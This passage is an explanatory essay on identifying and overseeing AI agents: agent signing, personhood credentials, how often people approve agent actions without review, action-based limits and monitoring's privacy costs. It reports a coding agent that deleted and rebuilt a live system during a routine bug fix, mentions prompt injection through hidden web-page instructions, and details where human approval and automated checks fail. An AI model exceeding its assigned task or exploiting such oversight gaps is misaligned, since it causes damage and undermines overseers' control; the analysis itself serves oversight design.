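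Signing is voluntary, and most web requests carry no signature. Meunier and Major point out that a site cannot tell from the missing signature whether a person or a program sent the request. Wang and colleagues, who compared agents with students on a flight-booking site, note that malicious operators can choose not to identify their agents. An unidentified agent that runs in its user's own browser, from the same network address, can look like the user to any site that does not record behaviour. Bollinger and colleagues add that outside investigators can see less as agents move from cloud services to people's own machines.

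### What proof of personhood can show

If agents will not identify themselves, a site could instead ask people to prove that they are human. A personhood credential lets them do this, ideally without revealing who they are. South and colleagues suggest combining it with delegation, so that a site for humans could admit an agent acting on behalf of a verified person.

The credential shows that a person was present when the site checked, but not that the person was unaided. A chess player who copies an engine's moves from his phone can pass the check honestly, and so can a student who retypes a chatbot's essay. As with a CAPTCHA, someone could also pass the check and then hand over to an agent. Repeating the check would make this less convenient, but the person could return for a few seconds each time.

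Proof of personhood is more useful against someone who operates many accounts. If a poker site allowed one account per verified person, a bot ring would need a separate person for each bot, which would raise its costs, although Bot Farm Corporation's franchises already had many willing partners. The credential would do little against cyborg propaganda, in which real supporters post AI-written messages from their own accounts.

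### Approvals without review

An approval in a log may also suggest more human control than there was. According to Anthropic, users of its coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of requests to carry out an action but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Most of the requests are probably safe, so the 97% does not show that people approve without reading. Checking whether people notice a dangerous request would be a better test of how carefully they review them.

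Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use the agent on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
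|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both the automated check and a tester's approval would have stopped 943 of the commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check alone. The testers had nothing of their own at risk, and they might have been more careful with their own code. Anthropic also published the results to support its decision to stop asking for approval by default. Even so, the testers missed six in seven dangerous commands, so they provided very little oversight.

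Surveys suggest that many developers know they approve agents' actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September. Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action, such as reading secret files or running destructive commands, without close review. Even among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% did this. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to do it (70%) than those who did not (43%). Heavier use of agents does not seem to explain this difference, which remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used them. The sample was not representative, and people may underreport their own carelessness. Only 20% said they logged or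 audited what their agents did, so most of these developers would have little to examine after an accident.

People outside the software industry also approve actions they did not ask for. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people supervise a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks. Those who had to approve every action allowed these seven 40% of the time. Some of these approvals may have been deliberate, since 88% of participants allowed a harmless phone call to the airport. Without the call, the rate falls to 32%, which still includes approvals for buying a lounge pass and reading private messages.

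A careful reviewer may also have too little information to judge a request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that inadequate user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the request did not explain what the command would do to the files. For example, a command that runs a setup script looks routine but does not show what the script will do.

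A log should therefore record what the person saw, how long they looked at it, how many requests they had already answered that day and what kind of approval they gave. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes some systems that require approval for a whole plan, and others that require it only when an agent tries to leave a sandbox, a restricted area where it can work freely. If Maria approved a plan, the log should not imply that she checked each of the 150 merges. Her company could measure how carefully its staff review requests by occasionally inserting a harmless imitation of a dangerous one, as Anthropic did.

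### Rules for actors and rules for actions

A company can set separate rules for people and agents, or limit certain actions no matter who performs them. Maria's company could forbid agents to delete customer records, or it could require a second person's approval before any person or agent deletes more than 100 in an hour.

The general limit works better when the harm is the same whoever causes it. It applies equally to Maria, an agent using her login and a thief who has stolen her password, so the company does not have to tell them apart. South and colleagues similarly argue for controlling access to files and services directly, since those controls still hold if someone tricks the agent. Bollinger and colleagues describe a December 2025 incident at Amazon Web Services in which a coding agent assigned a routine bug fix deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. Requiring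 a second person's approval to delete any live system might have prevented the outage, provided that person actually checked the request.

Limits on an agent's actions fail if they only lead to another request for approval. In Yan's experiment, one group set rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. The options were "allow", "ask" and "never", and the group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules. It let through 60% of the actions that went beyond the assigned tasks, compared with 40% for the group that was asked to approve each action. People had explicitly approved 133 of the 148 actions that went through, so a log would make most of them look like human decisions.

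The company also has to recognize the actions it wants to limit. Yan tested a language model that categorized tools by their descriptions. With a simulated "never" rule, the model failed to stop 14% of the tools the rule covered and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. A database can enforce a limit of 100 deletions exactly, but a rule against "publishing private information" depends on this kind of judgement.

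In a chess game or an exam, only rules about the actor make sense. A knight move is harmless in itself and breaks the rules only if the player got it from an engine. Restricting which moves are allowed couldn't prevent this, so organizers have to rely on supervision and on the moves played, which are imperfect evidence of engine use.

Separate rules also make sense for risks specific to agents. An agent that reads a web page may follow instructions that an attacker has hidden there, so a company might block it from sending email afterwards but still let an employee do so. This works well inside a company that issues its agents' credentials. On the open web, strict rules for agents may encourage operators to pass their agents off as human users, because agents that identify themselves would get less access.

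### The privacy cost

Records of control can reveal a lot about the people involved. Maria's instructions might mention a customer's illness or a colleague's mistake, and the times of her approvals show when she was at her desk. Web Bot Auth largely avoids this because Meunier and Major advise against keys tied to individual people. Delegation tokens are more intrusive because they name the user. South and colleagues suggest credentials that disclose only what a service needs. A supplier might then learn that an authorized employee had sent the agent, but not which employee.

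Monitoring everyone's behaviour to find hidden agents reduces privacy far more. Kang and colleagues cite a study of more than 150,000 people's browsing, in which users lost 78–85% of their anonymity within the first 60 seconds of a session. A website that collects such data to detect agents could also use it to recognize visitors who never gave their names.

The benefit can also be small, since mouse movements are unlikely to reveal that Maria is following a chatbot's advice. Recording her keystrokes might show that she was copying a long report, but it would also capture her private messages. An employer would do better to log its agents' actions in detail and limit the most harmful actions for everyone, which requires much less information about each employee. It could delete the text of instructions sooner than the tool calls, and read that text only to investigate a specific incident.

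An exam board or chess federation has fewer alternatives, because it cannot enforce its rules without watching people. It can at least limit close monitoring to the exam or game itself, and tell people beforehand what it will record and when it will delete the records.
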